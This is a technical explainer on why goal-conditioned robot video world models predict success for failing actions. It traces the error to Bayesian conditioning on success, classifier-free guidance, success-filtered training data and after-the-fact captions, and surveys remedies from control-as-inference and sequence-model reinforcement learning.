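# When goal-conditioned simulators predict what was asked instead of what would happen

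## Simulators that are told the goal

A world model, also called a dynamics model, is a learned program that predicts how a scene will develop. In robotics the prediction is usually a short video. The model takes a camera image, for instance of a robot arm at a table, and further input such as the arm's next movements, and generates the frames that should follow. Engineers use it in place of the physical robot, which is slow and costly to run. Many of these models also receive a sentence that names the task, and many were trained on recordings in which the task nearly always succeeded. Either the sentence or the training recordings can lead the model to show success for a movement that would fail.

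*MIRABENCH* (Yang, Shen et al., 2026) tests for this error using ordinary manipulation tasks. One test starts from recorded motor commands that make a humanoid robot pick up an apple and place it in a crate. The researchers leave the arm commands unchanged but halve the hand commands from 40% of the way through the sequence. With this weaker grip, the apple should slip before it reaches the crate. Human annotators compared the videos a model generated from the original and weakened commands. Across the tasks, they saw the original success carried over, at least mildly, in most of the weak-grip videos.

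The expected slip in that test is inferred from physics. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, ran altered commands on a real Franka arm. From the same starting position, the original sequence succeeded and the altered one failed, but the model's video of the altered one looked like a success. Running the commands is worthwhile because altered sequences don't always fail. In their simulated evaluation sets, which use the same kinds of alteration at various strengths, more than half of the altered sequences still completed the task.

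The error matters because of how developers use the videos. *Robotic Video World Models* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2026) surveys these uses. A developer can have the model predict the results of several candidate movements and send the best one to the robot, or test a policy (the program that chooses the robot's actions) inside the model and count the successes, without anyone having to reset the table after every trial. Developers also generate large amounts of footage to train new policies. A false success may lead a developer to send a bad movement to the robot, or it may inflate a policy's score. In training data, it teaches the new policy that a limp hand can lift an apple.

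### Terms, and how a video model works

An action is a motor command or a sequence of them. For the humanoid in the apple test, the command at each time step is a list of 29 numbers covering the arms, hands and waist. Goal text, or an instruction, is the sentence that names the task or the wanted outcome. A planner is a procedure that proposes actions, uses the dynamics model to predict the result of each, scores the predictions and picks the action with the best score.

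Most current video models work by diffusion. In training, the software adds random noise to a real video (usually a compressed version of it) in many small steps, and a neural network learns to estimate the noise. To generate a video, the network starts from pure noise and removes the noise it estimates, step by step, until clean frames remain. This process alone could produce any plausible video, so designers add conditions to guide it. The starting image typically joins the noisy video as extra channels. Text enters through cross-attention, a mechanism that lets each part of the video draw on the relevant words. Motor commands often enter by rescaling and shifting the network's internal signals. Many systems also use classifier-free guidance, which compares the network's estimates with and without a condition, such as the text, and exaggerates the difference to give that condition more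 influence on the result.

The training loss is the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖², where ε is the added noise, ε_θ is the network's estimate of it, x_t is the video after t steps of noise, and c is the conditions. *DreamDojo* (2026), which describes a robot world model trained on human videos, uses a closely related loss in which c includes text, starting frames and actions. The loss does not distinguish between a command that caused the motion and a sentence that says how the motion ended, so the network can use whichever input helps it reproduce the recorded frames.

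### Four designs

Designs differ in where the goal enters.

| Design | Inputs to the predictor | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only | Starting image, goal text | Video |
| Text-and-action | Starting image, goal text, motor commands | Video |
| Goal-free | Starting image, motor commands | Video or predicted state, which a separate score compares with the goal |
| World-action | Starting image, goal text | Video and motor commands |

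A text-only model samples from p(video | image, text). Lu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control*, prefer to call such models visual planners rather than dynamics models. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *From World Models to World Action Models*, treat an instruction as the most abstract kind of action, so they count the same system as a world model. The disagreement is partly about words, but it also reflects a real distinction, because a sentence can describe a motion or name a result. For text-only models, Yang and colleagues rewrote the weak grip as an attempt to pick up the apple with 0.1 newton of force, which describes a motion and leaves the model to predict the outcome. With "Put the apple on the bottom shelf", the outcome is given and the model has to fill in the motion. Many real instructions specify some of both.

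A video contains no motor commands, so a robot cannot execute it directly. An inverse dynamics model takes successive frames and infers the actions that would lead from one to the next, p(actions | video). Engineers train it on recordings that include both the frames and the commands. These models are also used outside planning. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes how the Video PreTraining project trained one on a small set of Minecraft recordings with known actions, then used it to label a far larger set of internet videos. In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) use one to measure the position of the robot's hand in generated videos. Its average error was about 3 millimetres on reference videos from a simulator.

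However, an inverse dynamics model does not check whether the frames it receives are physically possible. If the video shows an apple rising in a loose hand, the model returns commands to raise the hand, whether or not the apple would rise with it. *Grounding Generated Videos in Feasible Plans via World Models* (2026) reports that generated plans that violate physical constraints lead to failures when an inverse dynamics model converts them into actions.

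The text-and-action design adds the commands to the predictor's inputs: p(video | image, text, actions). Chen and colleagues define their simulators this way. In principle, the instruction should then be almost redundant, because it can affect the apple only through the robot's movements, which the commands already specify. The camera image is incomplete, so a phrase such as "the full carton" may still supply a fact that the pixels lack. But the instruction also carries information about how recorded attempts at the task ended, and a network trained on those recordings can learn that too (the next section gives the probability behind this). This design is the most misleading of the four because its output looks like the consequence of the commands even where the text has determined it.

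In a goal-free design, the predictor never receives the goal. Wang, Wei and Ling (2026), in *Grounding Spatial Relations in a Compact World Model*, built one for a simulated table on which a planner must push a block to, say, the left of another. The planner samples many sequences of eight pushes. For each sequence, the dynamics model predicts where the blocks will end up, and a cost function measures how far that arrangement is from the requested one. The planner narrows its sampling towards the sequences predicted to end closest to the requested arrangement, executes the first push of the best one, and repeats the process from the new state of the table. The instruction affects which sequence the planner chooses, but not what the model predicts for a given sequence. Wang and colleagues also trained versions in which the predictor receives the goal, and note that conditioning the dynamics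 on language is an established practice.

A world-action model generates both video and actions from an image and text, p(video, actions | image, text). Lu and colleagues also use the name for a text-only model followed by an inverse dynamics model, because together they produce the same outputs. The video and actions can disagree even when one network generates both. In *Achieve What You Imagined*, Qiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) found cases with NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 in which the video showed the finished task but the actions failed to achieve it. They call this the imagination–consequence gap.

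The gap is not universal, because a world-action model can predict its own failure. *GreenWAM* (2026) reports a review of 20 randomly drawn failures of another world-action model in uncluttered scenes. In 19 of them, the generated video correctly showed how the robot would fail, such as by never releasing a block or by dropping an object beside the target. Those failures came from a bad choice of action. In scenes with randomized appearance, 13 of 20 failures came from how the model perceived the scene. Twenty videos per setting from one model is a small sample, but it is enough to show that correct predictions of failure are possible.

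### Two questions

The designs predict different things, and much of the trouble comes from confusing them. One predicts what would follow from given actions, or p(future | image, actions). The other predicts what reaching the goal would look like, which is closer to p(future | image, goal reached). Qiao and colleagues use both in their training method. From the same camera image, they generate one video conditioned on the instruction, and a separate model generates another from the proposed commands.

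Asking a simulator what success would look like is legitimate. In *Goal Force* (2026), a user draws an arrow on a domino to show how it should be pushed, and the model generates a ball that rolls in and hits it. The user doesn't specify an action, so the video can't get one wrong. A person or planner looking for ideas can use this kind of output and check afterwards whether the idea is feasible.

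A single network can serve both purposes. The model in *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) learned to complete partly hidden videos. When the user reveals the robot's motion, it fills in what happens to the objects. When the user reveals the desired motion of an object, it fills in a robot behaviour that fits, even though only robots were revealed in training. Cosmos 3 has separate modes for forward dynamics (predicting from actions), inverse dynamics and a joint policy, as *HWAM* (2026) notes, so the choice is explicit. Whether a video shows what would happen or what was asked for depends on the inputs and on how the person or program using the video interprets it, so the frames alone are not enough to tell.

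If someone supplies the starting image and asks for a video of the apple arriving in the crate, a clean lift is a correct answer. But if they supply the weakened hand commands and ask what those commands will do, the same frames are wrong, and a planner that relies on them will make the robot drop the apple.

### Which errors are which

Optimism bias is predicting, for whatever reason, that failing actions will succeed. Yang and colleagues measure it as the share of failing action sequences for which the generated video shows the task succeeding. Failure preservation is one minus that share. Wishful bias is the part of optimism bias that comes from the goal text. To isolate it, an experimenter has to keep the image and commands fixed and change only the text. If the video shows a failing grasp succeeding only when the instruction says "lift the carton", the instruction caused the error. If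 the video also shows success without the instruction, the error has another cause, such as a success prior, which is a learned expectation that tasks of this kind succeed.

A milk carton example in the MiraBench collection shows how hard it can be to tell from a single video why a model wrongly predicted success. Wan2.2 was given an image and text saying that the robot tries to lift the carton "but failed", and it generated a video of a clean lift. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a success prior. Another explanation is that the model responded to "lift" and not to "but failed". Mei and colleagues describe partial instruction-following as a common weakness of video models, and one video is not enough to tell which explanation is right. The cause is easier to narrow down for models that run on raw motor commands. Yang and colleagues list only a first frame and the commands as inputs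 to those models, so goal text is an unlikely source of their false successes.

Ordinary physical errors are separate from errors about the outcome. In another MiraBench video, a robot moves a slice of toast from a plate to a toaster, as instructed, so the outcome is right, but several slices melt together into one lump. By contrast, the milk carton kept its shape and appearance in all 16 frames that the evaluation sampled, and only the outcome was wrong. A check for warped or vanishing objects would not detect that error.

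Xu and colleagues also call a model failure-insensitive when its predictions do not distinguish actions that succeed from actions that fail. Such a model need not be optimistic. If it predicted failure for every action, its optimism bias would be zero, but a planner still could not use it to tell a firm grip from a weak one.

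## Why conditioning on success changes the prediction

A model that takes success as given makes a different prediction from one that doesn't, even if both have learned the physics perfectly. Improving a model's knowledge of physics therefore cannot, on its own, remove every false success. Bayes' rule gives the size of the difference between the two predictions.

### The derivation

Let s be the present state, a the action, s′ a possible next state, and G the event that the robot reaches its goal. There are two ways to write the probability that s′ occurs and the robot also reaches the goal:

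p(s′, G | s, a) = p(s′ | s, a) · p(G | s′, s, a)

p(s′, G | s, a) = p(G | s, a) · p(s′ | s, a, G)

Setting the right-hand sides equal and dividing by p(G | s, a) gives

p(s′ | s, a, G) = p(s′ | s, a) · p(G | s′, s, a) / p(G | s, a)

The left side is the prediction given success. The factor p(s′ | s, a) is the dynamics, or how often the action leads to s′ regardless of the goal. The numerator p(G | s′, s, a) is the chance of reaching the goal once s′ has occurred. If the robot still has moves to make, this chance depends on how it usually acts from there. The denominator p(G | s, a) is the action's overall chance of success, which is the average of the numerator over the next states the action might produce. Conditioning on success therefore makes next states that are better than average for the goal more likely than they are under the dynamics, and worse ones less likely.

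Suppose a robot pinches a milk carton by its cap. The carton hangs level 20% of the time and tilts 80% of the time, and the robot then lifts 40% of the level cartons and 2.5% of the tilted ones. Its overall chance of success is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.1. Given success, the probability that the carton hung level is 0.2 × 0.4 / 0.1 = 0.8. The dynamics make a tilt four times as likely as a level carton, and conditioning on success reverses those odds. The distortion appears in the middle of the video, well before the outcome.

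Conditioning on success doesn't change the prediction when every possible next state is equally good for the goal, or when only one next state is possible. Levine (2018) points out the second case, that of deterministic systems, in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. A robot's world may be close to deterministic, but its camera doesn't show how full the carton is or how slippery the cap is. The same image and commands can therefore lead to different outcomes, and a model given only those has to treat the difference as chance.

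An instruction such as "lift the carton" describes what somebody wanted, which is not quite the same as G. If half the training recordings with that instruction ended in a drop, a well-trained model would show a drop about half the time. Conditioning on the instruction approximates conditioning on G only to the extent that the recordings labeled with it ended in success (the next section explains why they usually do).

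### Two actions that look the same

Suppose gripping the carton firmly around its body succeeds 90% of the time and pinching the cap succeeds 10% of the time. Let s′ now be the final state, either "lifted" or "dropped". The numerator is 1 for "lifted", because lifting the carton achieves the goal, and 0 for "dropped".

Firm grip: p(lifted | s, a, G) = 0.9 × 1 / 0.9 = 1

Cap pinch: p(lifted | s, a, G) = 0.1 × 1 / 0.1 = 1

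In both predictions, the carton is certain to be lifted. A planner that scores the predicted videos will therefore score them equally, because the formula divides out p(G | s, a), the only number that distinguishes the two actions. Something irrelevant to success will then break the tie. If the planner breaks ties by choosing the shorter movement and the cap is nearer, it will choose the pinch, and the robot will drop 90 cartons in 100.

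Conditioning on success is much safer when predicting the action than when predicting the result. The same rule gives p(a | s, G) = p(a | s) · p(G | s, a) / p(G | s). If the recorded robots used both grips equally often, 90% of the successes came from the firm grip, so conditioning the action on success does distinguish the two grips. How well this works depends on how often the recordings contain each action, which causes a separate problem discussed below.

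Classical planning has a deliberate version of the same shortcut. In all-outcomes determinization, the planner picks both an action and which of its possible outcomes will occur. *Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning with Uncertainty and Risk Awareness* (2024) describes this as a way to encourage exploration, but notes that it leads to bad policies when the useful outcomes are rare. The fix is to penalize the planner for choosing unlikely outcomes. If the penalty is −log p, for instance, it would be about 0.11 for the firm grip and 2.3 for the pinch. Computing this penalty requires p, the outcome's probability without conditioning on success, which a model that only predicts given success cannot provide.

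### Actions that cannot succeed

If an action can never reach the goal, p(G | s, a) is zero. The numerator is also zero for every next state the action can produce, so the formula becomes 0/0 and the conditional prediction is undefined. For example, a robot that closes its hand on empty air can't lift the carton, so there is no correct prediction of what happens next given that this action lifts it.

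A neural network returns a video anyway. No correctly labelled recording can pair this action with success, so the network was never trained on that combination. It extrapolates from recordings with a similar action or a similar goal. The video might match the action and show an empty hand, or match the goal and show a rising carton, and probability theory gives no reason to prefer either.

In practice, conditioning on success causes problems even when the probability of success is above zero. If an action succeeds once in a million tries, the conditional prediction is well defined: the action succeeds. But almost no dataset will contain an example. There is also some evidence that generative planners don't satisfy hard constraints on their own. *Diffusion-based Planning with Learned Viability Filters* (2025) reports that diffusion models trained to generate plans do not fully satisfy them,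 particularly when the training data come from a random environment.

### Control as inference

Researchers in reinforcement learning (training programs to choose actions that earn reward) met this problem long before robot video models existed. One line of work, control as inference, treats planning as inferring what the agent probably did, given that everything goes well. This is attractive because planning can then use many existing inference algorithms.

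In Levine's tutorial, each time step has a state, an action and an extra yes-or-no variable O, where O = 1 means that the step was optimal. The probability of O = 1 is exp(r(s, a)), where the reward r is assumed to be zero or negative so that the result is a valid probability. Conditioning on O = 1 at every step makes a trajectory's probability proportional to its probability under the dynamics times the exponential of its total reward. If the dynamics are deterministic, the most probable trajectory is the feasible one with the highest total reward, as in ordinary planning.

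With random dynamics, the conditioned distribution has three parts: p(a | s, O) for the actions, p(s′ | s, a, O) for the dynamics and p(s₁ | O) for the starting state. The agent controls only the actions. The dynamics term is the success-conditioned prediction derived above, with O in place of G. Conditioning on success also biases the agent's estimate of the starting state if part of that state is hidden. A robot that can't see how full a carton is would plan as though it were light, because a light carton makes success more likely.

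The effect on decisions appears in the formula for an action's value. Under this kind of inference it is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp V(s′)]

where V(s′) is the value of the next state and E is the average over next states. Suppose a gamble leads to a state worth 0 with probability 0.1 and to a state worth −10 otherwise, while a safe action always leads to a state worth −5. Ignoring the immediate reward, the formula values the gamble at about −2.3 and prefers it. Its true average is −9. One good outcome dominates the exponential even when it is unlikely, and Levine describes the resulting behaviour as risk-seeking.

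Levine's remedy is to keep the original probabilities for the starting state and the transitions, and let only the policy change. The value of an action becomes r(s, a) + E[V(s′)], which takes an ordinary average over next states, and the safe action wins with a value of −5 against −9 for the alternative. This method is a recognised form of approximate inference called structured variational inference, so it stays within the probabilistic framework.

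The remedy requires access to p(s′ | s, a), either as a known formula or through experience in the real environment. If an engineer learns the dynamics from data biased towards success, freezing them preserves that bias.

Later work has mostly refined this diagnosis. In *What type of inference is planning?*, Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) argue that planning is a distinct type of inference, and that the types earlier researchers used are adequate only when there is little randomness. They write each type as an optimisation that differs only in its entropy term, which measures how spread out the possibilities are. For planning, this term includes the spread of next states for a given action but not the spread of actions. Their method has a risk setting, λ. The method still favours gambles when λ is above zero, and maximises ordinary expected reward as λ approaches zero. Their central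 theorem assumes the dynamics are known, as Levine's remedy does.

The problem is now called "optimistic inference" in this literature. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, describe it as a known challenge whenever a planner conditions on the goal being achieved. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) drops the optimality variables and instead infers a distribution over whole policies. Each policy's probability depends on its expected total reward, so lucky outcomes count only in proportion to their actual probability.

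### Mistaking luck for skill

Around 2021, a simpler way of learning from recordings became popular. Decision Transformer, the best-known example, is a sequence model that learns to predict the next action from the preceding states and actions and the return that followed in the recording. To use it, a developer specifies a high return and executes the actions it predicts. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies Bayes' rule to this prediction. In the ideal model, the probability of each action is its frequency in the recordings multiplied by how many times as often it led to the requested return as the average action did.

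That would be fine if the recordings contained every action equally often. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives an example close to the two grips. One arm of a slot machine pays out 90% of the time and the other 10%, but the recorded player pulled the better arm in only 10% of plays. In 1,000 plays, the better arm produces about 90 wins from 100 pulls, and the worse arm about 90 wins from 900 pulls. Both arms appear equally often among the wins, so a model trained only on wins picks between them at random and wins half the time instead of 90%.

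The model has learned the recorded probabilities correctly, so more data doesn't help. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows this with a game in which one action always gives a reward of 1, while a gamble sometimes gives 1 but averages −2.5. Among recorded plays with a reward of exactly 1, a third came from the gamble. A policy that copies those plays therefore gambles a third of the time and averages about −0.17, even with unlimited data.

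*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reports the same result in a simulated driving task. A car follows another that brakes hard in half the trials and speeds away in the rest, with no warning of which it will do. When the researchers conditioned Decision Transformer on the highest return in the data, it crashed every time the leading car braked. A lower target return stopped the crashes but made the car drive too cautiously when the road was clear. Tuning the target by hand produced reasonable driving, but the researchers thought the best value was arbitrary and would be hard to guess in a new setting.

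Their "optimism bias" is a preference for the action with the best possible result, which differs somewhat from predicting success for an action that fails. It can arise even when the predictions are right. Trajectory Transformer, a related method, generates actions and outcomes together and keeps the sequences with the highest return. Suppose one action leads to a return of +10 or −10 with equal chance, and another to 6 or 4. Even if the model predicts all four outcomes accurately, the search picks the first action because the sequence ending in +10 scores best, so it has in effect conditioned on luck.

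#### What the remedies do

Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and perfect training, a policy trained this way reliably achieves a goal if and only if conditioning on that goal doesn't change the probabilities of the states given the actions so far. This means the fraction in the derivation must equal 1. In the gambling game, the goal "earn a return of 1" fails this condition, while "take the action that averages 1" meets it.

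Their method, ESPER, looks for conditions that pass this test. A network sorts the recorded trajectories into clusters. Training rewards the network when the cluster label helps to predict the agent's actions, and penalises it when the label helps a dynamics model to predict the next state. This tends to remove labels that reveal luck. ESPER then replaces each trajectory's return with the average for its cluster and trains the policy on those averages. In the gambling game, ESPER averaged 1.0, the maximum, while Decision Transformer averaged −0.02. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, ESPER scored 0.81 and Decision Transformer scored 0.57.

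Paster and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a reasonably good dynamics model, that its adversarial training is sensitive to settings, and that different runs can produce different clusters. Visual goals matter most for a video model, but they tested the method only with returns as goals and name visual goals as an open case.

*Dichotomy of Control* uses a stricter formulation. The policy receives a learned summary z of the future, but z must carry no information about the next reward or state beyond what the history and action already provide (formally, the conditional mutual information is zero). A separate value function ranks candidate summaries, and the policy acts on the best one. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues prove that the return predicted for a chosen z equals the policy's actual return. In the slot-machine test, their method came close to the best possible performance.

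The proof assumes perfect optimisation and covers only summaries that occur in the data. In practice the researchers replace the exact constraint with a penalty, so the summaries can still reflect some luck. For robotics, the more serious assumption is that transitions occur with the same probabilities in the data as in the environment. This is false if someone has removed the failed attempts. The transitions in the data then follow p(s′ | s, a, G), and a summary can satisfy the constraint perfectly with respect to the wrong dynamics.

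Villaflor and colleagues separate the policy from the world model and give each a small set of discrete codes. The policy's codes stand for driving styles, and the world model's codes for things the traffic might do. The planner tries every combination, at most 256, and chooses the style whose worst predicted future is best. In the braking task, this avoided every crash and matched the best controller in the training data. On NoCrash, a harder simulated driving benchmark, it completed 96.3% of routes. Plain imitation completed 95.3%, a difference small enough to be noise, and Decision Transformer conditioned on the maximum return completed 92.0%. Implicit Q-Learning, which uses neither a world model nor a target return, completed 99.0%.

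Planning for the worst case may not separate the two grips, because both can fail. If the world model produces a failing future for each, their worst cases are equal and the planner again can't distinguish 90% from 10%. To distinguish them, it would have to weigh the futures by probability, which again requires accurate dynamics.

### Classifier-free guidance as a tilt

Classifier-free guidance adds a further push towards the text. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, train a single network both with the condition and with it randomly removed. At each step of generation the sampler combines the two noise estimates:

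ε_guided = ε(no text) + w · [ε(text) − ε(no text)]

At w = 0 the text has no effect, and at w = 1 the result is the ordinary conditional estimate. Above 1 the sampler goes past it in the same direction. (Ho and Salimans number the scale differently, so their 2 is 3 here.) If x is a video and c the text, this formula aims at the distribution

p_w(x | c) ∝ p(x)^(1−w) · p(x | c)^w

This equals p(x | c) multiplied by [p(x | c) / p(x)]^(w−1). The extra factor boosts videos that the text makes more likely and penalizes those it makes less likely. *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) describes this as tilting the distribution by a likelihood ratio. Setting w = 1 removes the tilt.

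Suppose 50% of a model's videos show success without the text and 70% with it, and let w = 3. For simplicity, assume the text raises the probability of every successful video by one factor and lowers the probability of every failed video by another.

Success: 0.5^(−2) × 0.7³ = 4 × 0.343 = 1.372

Failure: 0.5^(−2) × 0.3³ = 4 × 0.027 = 0.108

Dividing 1.372 by the total of 1.480 gives 0.927. The model therefore shows success about 93% of the time, although the training data support 70%. At w = 5, the figure would be nearly 99%.

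Guidance amplifies the text's effect on the prediction. If the text carries no information about the outcome, the ratio is 1 and the success rate does not change. If the text makes failure more likely, a larger w exaggerates the predicted failure rate.

The arithmetic is more worrying when applied to the two grips. Suppose a simulator that receives the motor commands but no text correctly shows success 90% of the time for the firm grip and 10% for the cap pinch. Now suppose that adding the sentence "lift the carton" at w = 1 multiplies the odds of success by 2.25 for both, which raises the rates to 95% and 20%. At w = 3 they rise to 99% and 56%. A planner with hundreds of videos per action could still rank the grips, but one that generates a single video for each would see both succeed in about 55% of its decisions, when the true figure is 9%.

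#### How far the formula holds

Real samplers only approximate this distribution. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, explain that guidance adds noise to each of the two distributions before combining them, which differs from combining them first and then adding noise. They exactly solve a case with bell curves whose variance is 2 without the condition and 1 with it. At w = 3, the formula gives a variance of 0.5, while a standard sampler that adds fresh noise at each step (DDPM) gives about 0.39 and a deterministic one (DDIM) gives 0.25. Both results are narrower than the formula's, so the 0.93 above illustrates the direction and rough size of the effect, and the real figure could be higher or lower.

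Errors in the network's estimates add to this. *Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) summarises a theoretical result that, at large enough guidance scales, even a small error can push samples well outside the range of the target distribution. In a robot video, this might produce frames that match neither the text nor the physics.

Users accept these distortions because they want good-looking pictures. *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (2026) notes that when practitioners use the older technique of guiding with a separate classifier and set the scale above 1, they want visually convincing samples and are no longer trying to sample the exact conditional distribution. That trade is fair for an illustration but not for a simulator, whose purpose is to sample the exact distribution.

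Direct measurements of how guidance strength affects physical plausibility are hard to find. The closest study is *When a Larger Guidance Scale Repairs Text-to-Video Failures* (Kang and Zwicker, 2026), which measured whether videos followed the prompt. On the text-to-video model Mochi, a larger guidance scale cut the failure rate for unusual combinations, such as a snowy beach, from 47.2% to 29.7%. It did not help with negations such as "no vehicles" (36.5% to 40.7%) or with events that must happen late in the clip, such as a wave flattening a sandcastle (49.5% to 52.7%, a difference that chance could explain). The prompts came from sets designed to provoke failures, and a second model gave a different pattern.

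These results complicate the simple tilt. Kang and Zwicker argue that a failed video is usually a good video of an easier prompt, with the difficult part left out. In the late-event cases, adding the event to the text barely changed the network's estimate. The scale is also a single number applied to every frame, so it cannot place an event at a particular moment. A dropped carton is a late event too, and probably a rare one in training, so raising the scale may do little to make a model show a drop, even when the text describes one.

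Claims about plausibility have weaker support. *ACG* (2025), which concerns robot policies, states that guidance often enforces the text too strongly and yields unrealistic samples, but it does not measure this effect on robot videos. Automatic scoring could also hide the effect. *Proprio* (2026) warns that when vision-language models score physical plausibility, their scores often also reflect how well the picture matches the text. A strongly guided video of a lifted carton matches "lift the carton" very well, so such a model might give it a higher plausibility score for that match, even if the lift is unrealistic.

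The direction of guidance matters as well as its strength. *Enhancing Physical Plausibility in Video Generation by Reasoning the Implausibility* (Hao, Chen and Mian, 2025) uses prompts that describe physically implausible versions of a scene and guides the generator away from them. It reports substantially better physical fidelity without retraining.

A robot system can also apply guidance towards success only to its actions. *Direct Experience World-Model Optimization* (2026) describes a world-action model with a learned "success" condition. When estimated progress stalls, the system uses guidance to shift its action estimates towards that condition, but it keeps the video prediction under the ordinary condition. This resembles Levine's remedy because conditioning on success changes the robot's actions without changing the forecast. The forecast is then only as reliable as the ordinary condition,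 which depends on the recordings it is based on.

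## How training data teach a model to expect success

Deleting failed recordings before training has the same effect as conditioning on success, even if the model never receives a goal. Suppose pinching the milk carton by its cap lifts it 10% of the time, and a team keeps every success but only 5% of the failures. Of 1,000 attempts, 100 successes and 45 failures remain, so 69% of the recordings show a lift. A model that fits these recordings perfectly will predict a lift 69% of the time.

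This is Bayes' rule again, with "the team kept the recording" in place of G. If p is the true success rate and k is the share of failures kept, the success rate in the data is

p / (p + k(1 − p))

Keeping 5% of failures multiplies the odds of success in the data by 20 for every action. The firm grip's success rate rises from 90% to 99.4%, and the gap between the two grips shrinks from 80 percentage points to about 30. At k = 0, both grips succeed every time in the data, exactly as if the model had conditioned on G. A team that knows k can correct the bias by counting each remaining failure 1/k times, or 20 times here. This doesn't work if the team has deleted every failure, because none remain to reweight.

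Failures can also be rare because the operators are skilled. A skilled operator seldom pinches the cap, but the few recorded pinches still end in a drop nine times in ten. The data therefore give the correct drop rate for pinches, which deleting failures would lower, but they contain too few pinches for a model to learn much from.

### What the datasets keep

*DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used collection of robot arm recordings from 564 scenes. The operators marked each attempt as a success or a failure. The stated size of 76,000 recordings counts only the successes, but the release also includes roughly 16,000 failures. If someone trains on the full release, about 83% of the recordings are therefore successes. The robot policy project *MolmoAct2* (2026) used a filtered version with 74,604 recordings, all successes.

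Keeping failures in the training data may not be enough if they lack text. Chen and colleagues pretrained one of their models on 92,917 DROID recordings, of which 18,863 had no description and received an empty string. *MolmoAct2* reports that DROID's extended annotations cover 95% of the successes. If the failures had no text at all, they and the remaining 5% of successes would total about 20,000 recordings, close to the 18,863 without descriptions. This suggests that the failures lack text, though it is only an inference from rounded totals. If so, the presence of text signals success regardless of its content, and classifier-free guidance would push the video further towards success.

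*OpenVLA* (2024), which introduced an open-source robot policy, replayed all 2,000 human demonstrations from the LIBERO benchmark in simulation and removed the 307 that failed. The share removed ranged from 9% in one group of tasks to 24% in the group with the longest tasks. The paper filtered them out because imitation learning "expects demonstrations to be successful". That makes sense for a policy, which should not copy a failed grasp, but a dynamics model needs such examples to learn what happens when a grasp fails.

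The practice has continued and now affects world models too. *Geometric Action Model for Robot Policy Learning* (2026) also removes unsuccessful LIBERO recordings. *La-JEPA* (2026) combines a policy with a latent world model, which predicts compressed states instead of video frames. It keeps 1,777 of the 2,000 demonstrations, while *OpenVLA* kept 1,693 of them, so whether a demonstration counts as a failure probably depends partly on the replay setup.

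*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes existing robot datasets in general as heavily biased towards success. An exception is the collection presented in *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (2025), which has 4,545 failures and 657 successes and is intended for teaching vision-language models to diagnose failures. A world model trained only on that collection could learn a bias towards failure, because the 13% success rate reflects the collection's purpose, not how often such actions normally work.

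### Instructions and captions

Whether the text is written before or after the recording matters as much as which recordings are kept. Suppose operators receive the instruction "lift the carton" 1,000 times and succeed 600 times. If every recording keeps that instruction as its caption, 60% of the recordings captioned "lift the carton" show a lift. Suppose instead that annotators watch the recordings afterwards and caption 600 of them "lift the carton" and 400 "knock over the carton". All 1,000 recordings are still in the data, but every recording captioned "lift the carton" now shows a lift.

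Captions describe what happens in their clips, so a model trained on them learns to generate video that matches the text. Such a model does not necessarily predict success. If the text describes a carton falling over, the model should show that. The problem arises when a user enters a goal, perhaps in the same words as a caption, and the model treats it as a description of what happened. If the user also supplies motor commands for a grip that is too weak, the model has to handle text describing success alongside commands that would fail, a combination that never occurs in accurately captioned data.

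Following the caption can't explain every false success, because the milk carton in MiraBench rose even though the text from Yang and colleagues described a failed lift.

A command's wording does not show whether it was written before or after the attempt it describes. In the DROID project, a screen showed the operator a task before each attempt. Crowd workers later wrote up to three commands for each recording. These commands read like instructions, but the workers could have known the outcome when they wrote them.

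*Robotic Skill Acquisition via Instruction Augmentation with Vision-Language Models* (Xiao, Chan and colleagues, 2022) used both commands given before demonstrations and descriptions written afterward. Operators received one of 551 set commands before each of about 80,000 demonstrations. For 2,800 of these, annotators later saw only the first and last frames and wrote how someone should command a robot to get from one to the other. The researchers used these descriptions to fine-tune CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The fine-tuned model then chose descriptions for the larger set, again based on the first and last frames.

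With this method, if an operator is told to pick up a can but knocks it over, the recording may be relabelled as a correct demonstration of "knock over the can". This helps when training a policy, and Xiao and colleagues found that the added text improved performance on 60 new instructions. But a world model can't learn from the relabelled recording that trying to pick up a can may knock it over.

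### One action per scene

A model may not need to use the action to fit the data, even if every failure is kept and every instruction is written in advance. Xu and colleagues prove this for a simple predictor of success or failure. Each record i has a context xᵢ (such as the camera images and the task), an action aᵢ and an outcome. Their Proposition 1 assumes each context appears with only one action, so aᵢ = π(xᵢ) for some function π.

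Take any predictor f(x, a) that uses the action, and define another, h(x) = f(x, π(x)), that receives only the context. For every record,

h(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ, π(xᵢ)) = f(xᵢ, aᵢ)

The two predictors give the same answer on every record, so they have the same training loss. If every recording of a particular carton shows a firm grip, "a firm grip lifts this carton" and "this carton gets lifted" fit the recordings equally well. The predictors differ only on the cap pinch, which the recordings don't contain.

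The result shows that a predictor can ignore the action without increasing its training loss, but not that a trained network will do so. Xu and colleagues note that a network may learn about untried actions from related contexts, and that data from a policy with some randomness need not satisfy the assumption. They prove the result for a simplified yes-or-no loss, not for the losses used to train real video models. Because two camera images are almost never identical, most real datasets literally meet the assumption, including those from which networks do learn the effects of actions. In practice, learning these effects probably depends on whether *similar* scenes appear with different actions.

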